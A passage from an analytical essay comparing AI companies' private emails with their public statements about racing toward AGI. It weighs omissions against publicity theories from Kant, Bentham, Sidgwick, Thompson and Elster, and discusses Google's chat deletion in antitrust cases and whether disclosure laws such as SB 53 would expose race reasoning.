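| **Microsoft:** Scott's email, June 2019 | Investment announcement, July 2019 | Omission | High: the chief executive endorsed it |
| **Meta:** Al-Dahle on winning, October 2023 | Zuckerberg's letter, July 2024 | Match on the ambition, change of emphasis | Low: different writers, nine months apart |
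| Email on pirated books, undated | Llama 3 release, April 2024 | Omission | Medium: planned silence, but no firm date |
| **xAI:** company registration, March 2023 | Open letter on a pause, March 2023 | Omission | High: an official record from the same month |

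## When is it wrong to keep a reason for racing from the public?

Most of the gaps between the companies' private and public accounts are omissions. No company can publish every reason for every decision, so an omission is wrong only if the company owed the missing reason to somebody. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about when powerful people owe others their reasons, mostly with governments in mind. They use the word "publicity" for the demand that the powerful be able to state those reasons openly.

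### Kant's test and Luban's repair

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is "not consistent with publicity". A maxim is the rule someone acts on, including its purpose. To apply the test, a person imagines announcing the maxim and asks whether doing so would defeat the plan. If it would, because everyone would resist, Kant thought the resistance could only come from the injustice the plan threatened.

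One of Kant's examples resembles the reasoning behind an AI race. A state grows so powerful that its weaker neighbours consider attacking it before it attacks them. Kant answered that if they announced this as their rule, the stronger state would strike first, and they would bring about the danger they feared "even more certainly and quickly". He therefore judged the rule unjust. A laboratory that announces it must reach AGI before a dangerous rival may also make the rival hurry. But a company that trains a better model isn't attacking its competitor. An AI race most endangers the rights of bystanders, who bear the risk if any competitor neglects safety.

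Passing the test doesn't prove that a plan is just. Kant pointed out that anyone with "decidedly superior power" doesn't need to hide their plans. A developer far enough ahead could announce almost any plan and still carry it out. A company could also pass the test while keeping its emails private. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the test applies only to the maxim, not to the action itself or the person's actual motives.

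The American legal philosopher David Luban examined Kant's idea in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). He traced it to the Enlightenment's faith that ordinary citizens can judge political affairs for themselves, and contrasted that faith with the view of Plato and Machiavelli that governments need lies. Two difficulties he discussed matter for companies.

Kant's test of whether a maxim could be made public depends on how general the maxim is. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, because the criminals would hide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the raid is hardly unjust for that reason. The police could announce a broader rule, that they sometimes raid criminals without warning. Similarly, in 2017 OpenAI's founders could not have announced a plan to secure a chip maker's best hardware before Google could, but they could have said that they kept such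 deals private until they signed them. Kant never explained which version to test, so anyone who wants to pass can usually word the maxim vaguely enough.

The other difficulty is that an announced plan may fail for reasons unrelated to justice. Luban suggested counting the failure as evidence of injustice only if whatever would defeat the plan is at least partly morally justifiable. The mafia has no justified claim to a warning, but a small country has every right to resist a neighbour that plans to take it over. This change makes the test far more useful for judging companies, but the test no longer gives the easy answer Kant hoped for, because someone must first decide whose objections are justified.

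### Bentham on watching the powerful

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, defended openness because of its effects. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In his *Essay on Political Tactics*, Bentham argued that a parliament should debate in public because power tempts the people who hold it, and public attention gives them a reason to resist. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a study of government secrets, quotes his description of secrecy as an "instrument of conspiracy".

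In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) quotes Bentham as allowing exceptions to openness where it would "favour the projects of an enemy" or needlessly injure innocent people. Bentham also thought secrecy was generally suitable in elections, because open voting exposes voters to pressure from people whose interests differ from the public's.

On Bentham's view, we should judge OpenAI's launch post by what outsiders could have done with the argument it left out. Altman had argued for the project in private by saying that someone would build AGI anyway and it should not be Google. If the public had known this, people could have asked why Google was a worse choice than a new laboratory, and whether another competitor would make AI safer or only bring it sooner. They might also have usefully challenged the founders' low opinion of DeepMind's chief executive, which the founders supported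 with almost no evidence in their emails.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy and Williams's reply

Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an act right. His example in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) was lying. An occasional lie may do more good than harm, but if people generally believed such lies were legitimate, their reluctance to lie would "decay and vanish". A utilitarian might therefore be right to tell the lie but wrong to defend it in public. Sidgwick added that this view of secrecy "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Luban called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

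A frontier developer could make a similar argument. Suppose its leaders believe that a careful company should build AGI before a careless one does, but expect that if this belief became popular, every laboratory would decide it was the careful one and speed up. On Sidgwick's reasoning, they should act on the belief and keep quiet about it. No released document shows an executive reasoning this way, but this is probably the best philosophical case for keeping a reason for racing from the public, because the motive for silence is to protect the public.

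The British philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He objected that it divides people into a few who know the real reasons for what happens and many whose beliefs the few manage, and that it does not value openness between the two groups for its own sake. He also doubted that anyone could live with the division, since a person who is honest only because honesty is usually useful will not have the settled habit of honesty that makes it useful.

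A utilitarian can reply that Williams has shown that the position is unattractive, but not that it leads to bad results. But there are also utilitarian reasons to doubt it. Pozen argues that people who hide even the existence of a decision lose the criticism that might correct it, and become more prone to groupthink. They also have to decide by themselves whether their goal is the right one. This is a particular problem in a race, because a laboratory's belief that it is more careful than its rivals needs outside criticism. If three companies each secretly believe they are the most careful, at least two are probably wrong, and none of them will hear the others' reasons.

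### Whether companies owe what governments owe

Most of this literature is about states, and there is a good case for not extending it to companies. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) describes the right to know as a right individuals hold against a government. One common basis for it is that citizens delegate power to officials, who must therefore account to them, but nobody delegated power to Altman or Brin. Private groups are also free to organise without explaining themselves, which protects unpopular campaigners as well as rich companies. Anyone who distrusts a company can refuse its products, and a legislature can regulate its conduct without knowing its reasons.

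Refusing to use the product gives people little protection, because someone who never opens a chatbot may still lose a job to AI or be harmed by an accident that a rushed release caused. Kant was writing about public law, but he was concerned with actions that affect other people's rights, and private actors take such actions too. Bruno argues that duties of transparency bind "public and private actors alike", but allows both to keep some things confidential.

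Pozen takes his central distinction, between shallow and deep secrets, from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who developed it in 1988 mainly for disputes between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her but not what anyone said, the secret is shallow, and if she doesn't know there was a meeting, it is deep. Scheppele considered deep secrets presumptively unjust, because people can't look for information they don't know exists. A complaint about a deep secret comes closest to an accusation of fraud when the person it was kept from was also plausibly entitled to the information.

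The public's entitlement to know a company's reasons is easiest to establish when the company has claimed to act for other people. OpenAI states in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests first and normally has to explain its decisions to that person. OpenAI can't comfortably claim this duty and also deny that the public is entitled to know its main reasons. Microsoft took on no such duty when it invested in OpenAI in 2019. People affected by the investment needed to know what risks it created, but they could judge those risks without knowing that Microsoft's chief technology officer was worried about Gmail.

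Private developers therefore owe the public some of what governments owe it. All of them owe bystanders an honest account of the dangers. A developer that asks for special trust because of its motives also owes an honest account of them.

### Lying, misleading and saying nothing

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants others to believe. A speaker can also mislead people with true statements, by choosing facts that will lead them to a false conclusion. Staying silent doesn't give people a new false belief, but it may leave one they already hold uncorrected.

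Alder, the invented company from earlier, illustrates all three. Suppose it cut its safety tests short to match a competitor's release date, and a reporter asks the chief executive whether it did. If she answers "No", she lies. She might instead say, "Our testers decide when testing is finished." This could be true if the testers signed the form after she told them the date, but it would mislead the reporter. If she says, "We don't discuss our internal schedules," she keeps what Scheppele calls a shallow secret, because the reporter knows that he has no answer and can ask someone else.

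People often excuse misleading statements by saying that the listener drew the false conclusion himself. This is a poor excuse when the speaker chose her words to produce that conclusion, and it is worse in a blog post, where readers can't ask a follow-up question. Kant also rejected this excuse, and criticised politicians for wording agreements so that they could later interpret them to their own advantage.

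American securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements. A half-truth, meaning a true statement that misleads because of what the company left out, can violate it.

A company doesn't mislead anyone about its strategy by saying nothing about it. But if it publishes an explanation that leaves out the central part, it may mislead people even if every sentence is accurate, because they have good reason to think they are hearing the whole story.

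### The three cases

In January 2016 Sutskever privately gave recruitment as a reason for OpenAI to share its research. When *Wired* asked about openness that spring, Brockman cited only the benefit to the world. Neither man is known to have lied, and leaving out the recruitment reason was a minor omission. OpenAI could have put that reason in a job advertisement without defeating its purpose, since it would have appealed to researchers who like to publish. People who turned down higher pay elsewhere partly for the freedom to publish had the best claim to know more. They most needed to know that this freedom might end, and Brockman did tell *Wired* that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous work.

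Anthropic's claim about a lasting lead is more serious. The company made the claim to investors in early 2023 but left it out of its public essay, *Core Views*. The plan passes Kant's test fairly easily, because the investor deck soon leaked and Anthropic went on raising money and training larger models. The essay could still have misled people, however. Anthropic had offered it as an explanation of its "strategy and goals", so readers could reasonably expect it to include such an important belief. The belief also concerned readers directly, because the leading companies were supposed to automate large parts of the economy in which those readers worked. *Core Views* therefore comes close to a half-truth, though the published extracts don't show that anyone at Anthropic intended to mislead.

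The third case is Brockman's description of the moral high ground as OpenAI's "biggest tool". Announcing this could do real damage, because a reputation for putting safety first helps a company less once people hear that the company values it as a way to compete.

How bad this is depends on which maxim Brockman was following. It may have been "Keep our safety promises, and benefit from being known for it". Plenty of honest businesses say something similar about their products, and OpenAI could announce this maxim without undermining it. Or it may have been "Keep our safety promises for as long as they help us compete". If OpenAI announced that, people would rightly stop relying on the promises, so the maxim fails even Luban's milder version of the test. Brockman's email fits the first maxim better, since he also asked for more safety work. But both maxims lead to the same behaviour until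 a promise becomes hard to keep. Later conduct is therefore better evidence than an email from a year when the promise was easy to keep, which can't fully distinguish them.

### Four defences of withholding

Companies can defend their secrecy as ordinary business confidentiality. Employees need to speak freely, partners expect discretion, and even freedom of information laws usually protect trade secrets. This justifies keeping most internal documents private, including nearly all the emails in the Musk case, but not hiding the kind of reason behind a major decision. Pozen observes that everyone knows US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and that keeping what they say secret seems to be enough for frank debate. An AI company's board could likewise keep its minutes private and still tell the public that it approved a larger model mainly because a competitor was about to release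 one.

A second defence is that different audiences need different amounts of detail. The price of chips, for example, matters to investors but not to most readers of a blog post. A shorter account is fair as long as it gives the same main reasons in roughly the same order. The defence fails when the general reader gets a different explanation. Anthropic's investor deck from early 2023 included something important that its public essay from the same period neither stated nor implied.

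Unequal access can also be wrong in itself. Bruno criticises the Obama administration's trade talks with Pacific countries because negotiators reportedly showed draft texts to large companies but not to labour groups or the public. He accepts that such talks may be confidential if the public ordinarily knows who is taking part, learns the final decisions promptly, and has a chance to debate major proposals before they take effect. A start-up seeking investment differs from a government negotiating a treaty, and it can choose whom it asks for money. But the public would want to debate a forecast that a few companies will soon be impossible to catch before it comes true, and in 2023 the first people to hear that forecast were those who might profit from it.

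Companies may also say that a plan would fail if rivals knew about it. This is often true, and Luban's repair shows when it is a good excuse. If Google had learned of OpenAI's interest in a particular chip maker, it might have outbid OpenAI. That would have been ordinary commercial rivalry, not a moral objection, so OpenAI did no wrong by keeping its interest secret. The excuse is much worse if the plan would fail because employees would resign, regulators would step in or donors would withdraw. They might have good reasons, and the company would be using its rivals as a pretext to stop them from acting on those reasons.

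The defence is also weak for the broad argument that a company must beat a named competitor, since the competitor usually already knows about the contest. DeepMind was preparing counteroffers to OpenAI's founding team before the launch post appeared, so it was the post's readers who didn't know about it.

A version closer to Sidgwick's is harder to dismiss. Publicly acknowledging the race might frighten other companies into moving faster, as in Kant's example of the weaker states. But if every developer keeps quiet for this reason, governments and the public can't see how far the companies are driving one another, which makes it harder to arrange a slowdown that all of them would prefer. Silence may be sensible for a few weeks around a particular decision, but keeping it up for years helps the race continue at least as much as it protects the public.

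The last defence is that everyone already knew the argument in outline. A secret that people can guess at is shallower, and therefore less objectionable. By 2023 the claim was largely true, since newspapers often wrote about an AI race and OpenAI's Charter had mentioned a competitive race five years earlier. It was less true in 2015, when OpenAI, then a new nonprofit, presented itself as a collaborator.

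It helps if a company admits that it relies on an argument, even when the argument is already widely known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three degrees of publicity: each person knows a fact, each also knows that the others know it, and people actively debate it. Rumours of a race can be enough for the first degree, but the third requires the company to acknowledge its reasons. Otherwise, its spokespeople can answer any criticism of race reasoning by saying that the company never relied on it.

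### Thompson's rule for keeping secrets

In his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy", the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep that type of secret is itself public and open to challenge. He called this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. Police sobriety checkpoints, Bruno's example of a legitimate secret tactic, fit this description. Drivers don't know where the next checkpoint will be, but they know that the police set them up, and they can ask their representatives to end the practice.

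A frontier developer that followed Thompson's proposal would publish a policy listing the kinds of strategic information it withholds, with the reason and a time limit for each. It could easily defend withholding information about merger talks, planned chip purchases and security weaknesses. The company would also commit to saying whether a competitor's plans had influenced a decision to train a model, release it or shorten its tests. Someone independent would need access to the withheld material to check that it matched the policy. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic agreed to admit in 2026 might do this, if they could read strategy memos as well as test models.

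Sometimes the company could refuse even to confirm that a document exists, because admitting to a file on a merger, for example, would reveal the merger. When US agencies do this, it is called a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such refusals can be acceptable if the public has debated the permitted grounds for them and procedural checks are in place.

OpenAI came closest to Thompson's standard when it discussed sharing its research. Brockman told *Wired* in advance that the company might stop sharing some of its results, and why, so people could object before it happened. OpenAI gave no similar notice about its strategy. In its launch post, it did not tell readers that it had competitive reasons it preferred not to discuss, so they had no cause to ask about them.

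One weak point of the proposal is that, as Thompson himself accepted, some policies work only if nobody knows, even in general terms, that they exist. Pozen notes that Thompson gave no examples and supplies two, a planned CIA assassination and an outbreak of an unknown virus that officials don't yet understand. It is hard to think of a reason for racing that needs this much secrecy, because a rival gains almost nothing from learning that a company keeps its merger talks private.

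The more serious problem is that Thompson wrote for democracies, where voters can remove the people who keep the secrets. A company could publish its secrecy policy, invite comments and ignore them all. The policy is open to debate in his sense only if someone outside the company can change it. For a private developer, that would probably be a legislature that decides which strategic information companies may withhold, or a board that is truly independent and knows enough to act. OpenAI's board had the formal power in 2022, but according to former directors, it did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch.

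### Which gaps are wrong

Contradicting a private statement in public would be wrong on every view discussed here except Sidgwick's, but it is harder to judge whether leaving something out is wrong. None of the released document pairs contains a contradiction.

Companies may usually leave out names, prices, deals in progress and secondary motives. Microsoft did nothing wrong by announcing its investment in OpenAI without disclosing how far it had fallen behind Google. OpenAI did not have to tell the public that it worried about looking small when it chose the size of its $1 billion pledge, provided the pledge was real. It also had no duty to name Google in its launch post. But it could have written that it expected someone to build AGI regardless and did not trust any existing company to do it first. That would have disclosed the founders' reason without attacking anyone. Because OpenAI was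 asking to be trusted as an institution with no interests of its own, leaving that reason out entirely was wrong, though not gravely so.

An omission is worse when a company asks people to do something and hides what it stands to gain if they agree. In March 2023 Musk called on other laboratories to pause, weeks after registering a company that would benefit if they did. He could have disclosed the company in one line and let readers decide how much to discount his advice. The company was not entirely secret, because its registration was a public record.

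Secrecy is most clearly wrong when a company plans to hide something from people who have a claim against it. According to an internal email, Meta's AI group could use a library of pirated books on condition that it did not disclose doing so. The plan depended on the authors not finding out. They were likely to object that Meta had taken their work without permission, which was at least a serious objection. A judge later accepted Meta's fair-use defence on the evidence those authors had presented, but they could put their case to him only because they had learned what Meta did.

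A change of emphasis is wrong when it would lead a reasonable reader to mispredict the company's behaviour. Someone who read the OpenAI Charter in 2018 might have expected the company to give up its lead more readily than the founders' talk of an "overwhelming hardware advantage" suggests. But the Charter did say that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, so the charge is weaker than if it had left this out entirely. The charge would be much stronger if a document from April 2018 showed the founders agreeing that no likely competitor would ever qualify for their help.

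## Does exposure make companies more candid, or only more careful?

Executives at every frontier developer now know that a private message may end up in a courtroom or a newspaper. They can respond by telling the public more of their real reasons, since those may come out anyway, or by writing less down. A company that did both would explain itself more fully in public but leave outsiders fewer records to check those explanations against.

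### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

The hopeful prediction comes from the political theorist Jon Elster. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he argued that people debating a public decision have to claim that the option they prefer is good for others, not just for themselves. He thought that people who repeatedly make such claims may gradually come to believe them, because it is hard to keep praising the common good without caring about it at all.

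Elster called the effect of an audience on self-interested speakers "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". His work on how assemblies write constitutions, including *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (2012), argues that even entirely selfish speakers have to give something up to sound fair. A speaker who appeals to a principle when it helps him looks like a fraud if he drops it when it hurts him. He also can't ask for exactly what he wants, because a principle that fits his interests perfectly will convince nobody.

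Suppose Alder, a fictional company, tells the public that it tests each model for three months because lives depend on it. The next year, its chief executive will find it hard to defend a three-week test, whatever she privately thinks about safety.

In his January 2018 email about the "moral high ground", Brockman listed staying a nonprofit and doing more safety work as ways to keep it. The commitment to staying a nonprofit was not very strong, since OpenAI had a for-profit company 14 months later, but the nonprofit controlled that company. When OpenAI later planned to end that control, critics quoted its founding promises against it, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The public promises had helped critics hold OpenAI to account, but charity law probably mattered more because the attorneys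 general could enforce it.

Elster did not think more publicity was always better. He compared the convention that wrote the US constitution behind closed doors in 1787 with the French assembly that met in front of crowds two years later. Secrecy made it easier for delegates to bargain over their interests, but it also let them change their minds without embarrassment. The public sessions in France encouraged speakers to try to please the crowd. An AI company's leaders may likewise reason better about a dangerous decision if their first thoughts stay private.

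The opposite prediction, that exposure makes companies more careful, requires fewer assumptions. If a frank email can make a company lose a lawsuit, its lawyers will tell people to stop writing frank emails. Leaders will have the same reasons for racing and make the same public statements, but the next set of court exhibits will reveal less.

### What lobbyists write in private

In *Backstage behaviour?*, the political scientist Daniel Naurin (2007) tested the hopeful prediction that an audience makes people switch from bargaining for their own side to arguing about the public good. He studied business lobbyists because they were probably the most market-minded people in politics, so if an audience had this effect, it should be easy to see in them.

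Naurin compared lobbying in Sweden with lobbying in the European Union's institutions in Brussels. Sweden has a very old and broad right of access to official documents, so a lobbyist who writes to a Swedish ministry should expect that anyone may read the letter. Brussels was less open. For the book-length version of the study, Naurin (2007) interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would act in set scenarios, and analysed a sample of lobbying letters that had once been confidential.

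Naurin found little support for the idea that publicity civilises people, which predicts that lobbyists will sound more selfish where fewer people are watching. He concluded that publicity's good influence was overrated. His evidence fitted negotiation theory better, which warns that openness can harm practical problem-solving and push the two sides further apart. But he also found that bargaining alone could not explain how lobbyists behaved behind closed doors, because they used public-spirited arguments there too. A plausible reason is that the officials they were writing to had to justify decisions in terms of the public interest, and could not use arguments about a company's profits to do so.

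This result helps in judging AI companies because it suggests that what a company writes depends at least as much on who will read it as on whether it is secret. Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck was private, and it made a commercial argument because investors wanted one. A confidential letter from Anthropic to a regulator would probably have sounded much more like *Core Views*.

The study has important limits as a guide to the emails in the Musk case. A lobbyist's confidential letter still goes to an outsider the lobbyist hopes to persuade, whereas Scott wrote to his own chief executive and Brockman wrote his diary for himself. Naurin also compared places with different rules, rather than the same people before and after their letters were exposed, as happened to OpenAI's founders. And a study of letters can't detect the ones people decided not to write.

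### Google's missing chats

Most of the evidence that exposed companies write less down, or keep less of it, concerns Google. In its case over Google's search business, the US Department of Justice said that the company's internal chat program generally kept "history on" chats for between 30 days and 18 months, and permanently deleted "history off" chats after 24 hours. Google had made "history off" the default for all chats between two people, so those chats were deleted unless somebody changed the setting.

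A company may normally delete what it likes, but once it expects a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires it to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic messages. If it fails to do so and the loss hurts its opponent's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling jurors to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the company.

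The first major ruling came in a group of cases that the games company Epic, several states and others brought over Google's app store. Google argued that it had taken "reasonable steps" and that the rule "does not call for perfection", according to the filings that Edelman collected in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. It added that the plaintiffs already had a "massive corpus" of contracts, emails and presentations, and could not explain why chats would contain evidence found nowhere else.

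Judge James Donato (2023) heard witnesses in January 2023 and ruled against Google that March over missing employee chats in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. According to Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*, he wrote that Google had given each employee "carte blanche" to decide which chats might be relevant and whether to save them. Google replied that its teams had worked conscientiously for years on the case. Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs from the dispute, and at Epic's trial he told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but it had plenty of other evidence, so nobody can say how much the inference mattered.

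In the search case, by contrast, Judge Amit Mehta imposed no penalty for the deleted chats, because he could reach his decision without presuming anything about them, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*. But in his August 2024 opinion, which found that Google had an illegal monopoly, he wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail, and he warned that a court might penalize Google next time.

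Mehta's opinion contains the most direct evidence for the pessimistic prediction. He observed that the Google case had produced few of the blatant messages that embarrassed Microsoft in its 1990s antitrust case, and thought Google had learned from Microsoft's experience and trained its employees not to create bad evidence. In a 2011 training presentation, Google told its search team to avoid words such as "market share" and "dominance", as well as metaphors about war, sport, or winning and losing.

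In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in a third case, over its advertising technology. She criticised it for misusing attorney-client privilege as well as for losing chats. Privilege lets a company withhold confidential messages in which it seeks legal advice, but Google employees had copied lawyers into messages mainly about business and marked them as privileged. Brinkema wrote that this conduct might well deserve a penalty, but she too had enough evidence to rule against Google without imposing one.

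Google lost on liability in all three cases despite deleting the chats, but the only penalties for the deletion were some legal fees and one damaging jury instruction. A cynical lawyer at an AI company could reasonably think deleting messages is worth those penalties. That would be risky, since judges have ended cases over deleted messages.

These findings are about one company, Google, which was worried about competition law. Nobody has counted how often its staff wrote candidly before and after the Microsoft case, so the findings can't show how large the effect was. They give another reason to be wary of Google's good result in the comparison of the six companies, because some of what its staff wrote to each other about AI competitors may have been deleted within a day.

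The training also seems to have had less effect on Google's most senior people. Brin wrote his memo about winning the race to AGI while two antitrust cases against Google were in the courts.

### Have AI companies changed since 2024?

Nobody appears to have documented a frontier developer keeping fewer records because of the emails published in 2024. The closest case is xAI. In a sworn statement that OpenAI filed, xAI's former finance chief said its leaders set their messages to delete automatically and that people used email much less there than at any other company in his 25-year career. He couldn't remember anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI when he worked there. In his view, Musk chose short deletion times "to ensure that communications were not preserved".

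Even if all of this is true, it probably isn't a reaction to the 2024 releases, because Musk was already publicly urging people to use Signal in January 2021. OpenAI asked the Texas court to order xAI to stop using disappearing messages and to appoint a neutral expert to investigate, but there is no known ruling on the accusation.

OpenAI's leaders were also careful before any lawsuit. In 2018, Altman preferred to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk by phone. Anyone who finds fewer candid emails from 2025 than from 2015 will need to rule out simpler explanations than exposure, such as the move from email to chat programs and the company's growth from a dozen friends to thousands of employees.

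There is more evidence that people kept writing things down. Amodei's message about Gulf money and Brin's memo both date from 2025, after the founders' emails had been in the news. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal Slack messages, which came out in October 2026, in which OpenAI's staff argued with Brockman until he gave way. A company with thousands of staff can't easily do all its business by phone. But leaks can only show what somebody wrote down, so they would look much the same if the most sensitive discussions had moved to calls or meetings.

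Moving conversations to private accounts doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI argued that it had no control over its employees' direct messages on X, because California bars employers from asking for access to them. But a magistrate judge ordered the companies to produce some of them, as SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang state law prohibiting employers access to employees social media* reported.

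In at least one case, OpenAI was more open because it expected exposure. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and explained, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). But the submission would soon have become obvious anyway, and the draft itself stayed private.

A staff memo from Brockman in early December 2026 is harder to interpret. He told employees to prepare for the "increasing scrutiny" of being a public company and said that revenue would be OpenAI's most important business measure, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", which counts money expected later for less than money now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned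 IPO*, connected this goal with the planned share sale.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, had said in an interview that the company was "not just in it for the profits" and that its mission was to make sure AI "benefits humanity". The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks* reported his remarks. They are compatible with the memo, but Taylor emphasized the mission, while the published parts of the memo are about money and contain no argument about a rival reaching AGI first.

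Brockman also wrote that revenue would pay for making AI cheaper and more widely available, and that staff should resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". One explanation, from Elster's theory, is that after ten years of talking publicly about the mission, OpenAI's leaders think in those terms among themselves. Lawyers had read Brockman's diary aloud in court that spring, so he may also have written the memo expecting reporters to see it, as they did almost at once. As more executives write with leaks in mind, private memos will become weaker evidence of what they think.

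### What the rules would have brought out

Several legal duties and two voluntary pledges now apply to what AI companies tell the public. None would have revealed Altman's 2015 argument that someone other than Google should build AGI first. They mostly concern false statements and dangerous products, whereas the companies' public accounts usually differ from their private ones by leaving out a reason.

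| Rule or pledge | Position in December 2026 | Would it reveal race reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for a prospectus | Covers Anthropic's published prospectus; OpenAI's draft is still confidential | Partly, if investors need it to judge the business |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if a statement about catastrophic risk is misleading without it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
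| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Reported in September 2026, with no known public findings | Officials could read it, but the public might not |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledges | Only if evaluators may read strategy documents |

A prospectus comes closest to forcing a company to be candid. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the filing misstates an important fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need in order not to be misled. An honest mistake is no defense for the company. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a statement of opinion can break this rule, for example if the company doesn't hold the opinion. If a company wrote "we believe our safety work comes before our market position" while its chief executive was emailing colleagues the reverse, those emails would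 give investors a strong argument.

The duty covers only facts that a reasonable investor would probably want when deciding whether to buy shares. Anthropic's expectation that AI systems will soon do much of its research clearly qualifies, and the company disclosed it. What OpenAI's founders thought of Hassabis probably wouldn't qualify, and OpenAI had no shares to sell in 2015 anyway because it was a nonprofit.

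Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies also commonly disclose long lists of risks. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words, about 30 percent of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti complained that the list presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, and he proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. He argued that some of that harm could eventually affect shareholders too. His proposal would add facts about harm but would not require a company to explain why it is moving so fast.

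Chakravorti also noticed that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements on AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The warning shows that the company's lawyers see the same danger that Google's did, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has become quieter, because it made those statements anyway.

OpenAI hasn't yet published a prospectus that readers can compare with its emails. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while people were so worried about AI safety. Mint reported in December that the company expected to list in 2027. US rules require OpenAI to publish the filing at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offer to investors. The filing will have to describe OpenAI's competitors and mission, and former staff and Musk's lawyers will be able to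 check those descriptions against a decade of private messages.

California's SB 53 forbids some AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models or about how they manage that risk. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few specified ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

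SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose their motives, so no company has to say "We are training this model because Google will otherwise train one first." The law could apply if competition had changed the safety work itself. For example, Alder's claim that its testers decide when testing is finished would be a misleading statement about managing a catastrophic risk if the tests it had cut short were for biological weapons. The law wouldn't have covered Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck, because the planned model needed only about a tenth of the computing that SB 53 sets as its threshold.

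SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who finds a memo about crushing a competitor, or a safety researcher who gives the memo to a newspaper, though other employment laws may help either of them.

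One of the law's rules could also work for companies' statements about strategy. A developer may black out parts of its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the type of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Thompson proposed something similar for government secrets. If the same rule covered companies' explanations of major releases, readers would at least know that a competitive reason had been left out, and the full record would still exist if a court asked for it.

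New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law after amendments. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. These duties should produce more and faster information about accidents, but they don't cover executives' discussions about how much risk to accept to stay ahead.

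The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company for deceiving consumers, including by omission. On 30 September, an official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can demand internal emails, so it could see the kind of reasoning that the Musk case revealed, but it normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. To prove deception, it would have to show that the claim or omission was likely to affect reasonable customers' decisions, such as which chatbot to pay for. A false promise about safety might meet that test, but a company's private fear of a competitor rarely does. The commission also has little power over genuine nonprofits, so it probably could not have acted over OpenAI's 2015 launch post.

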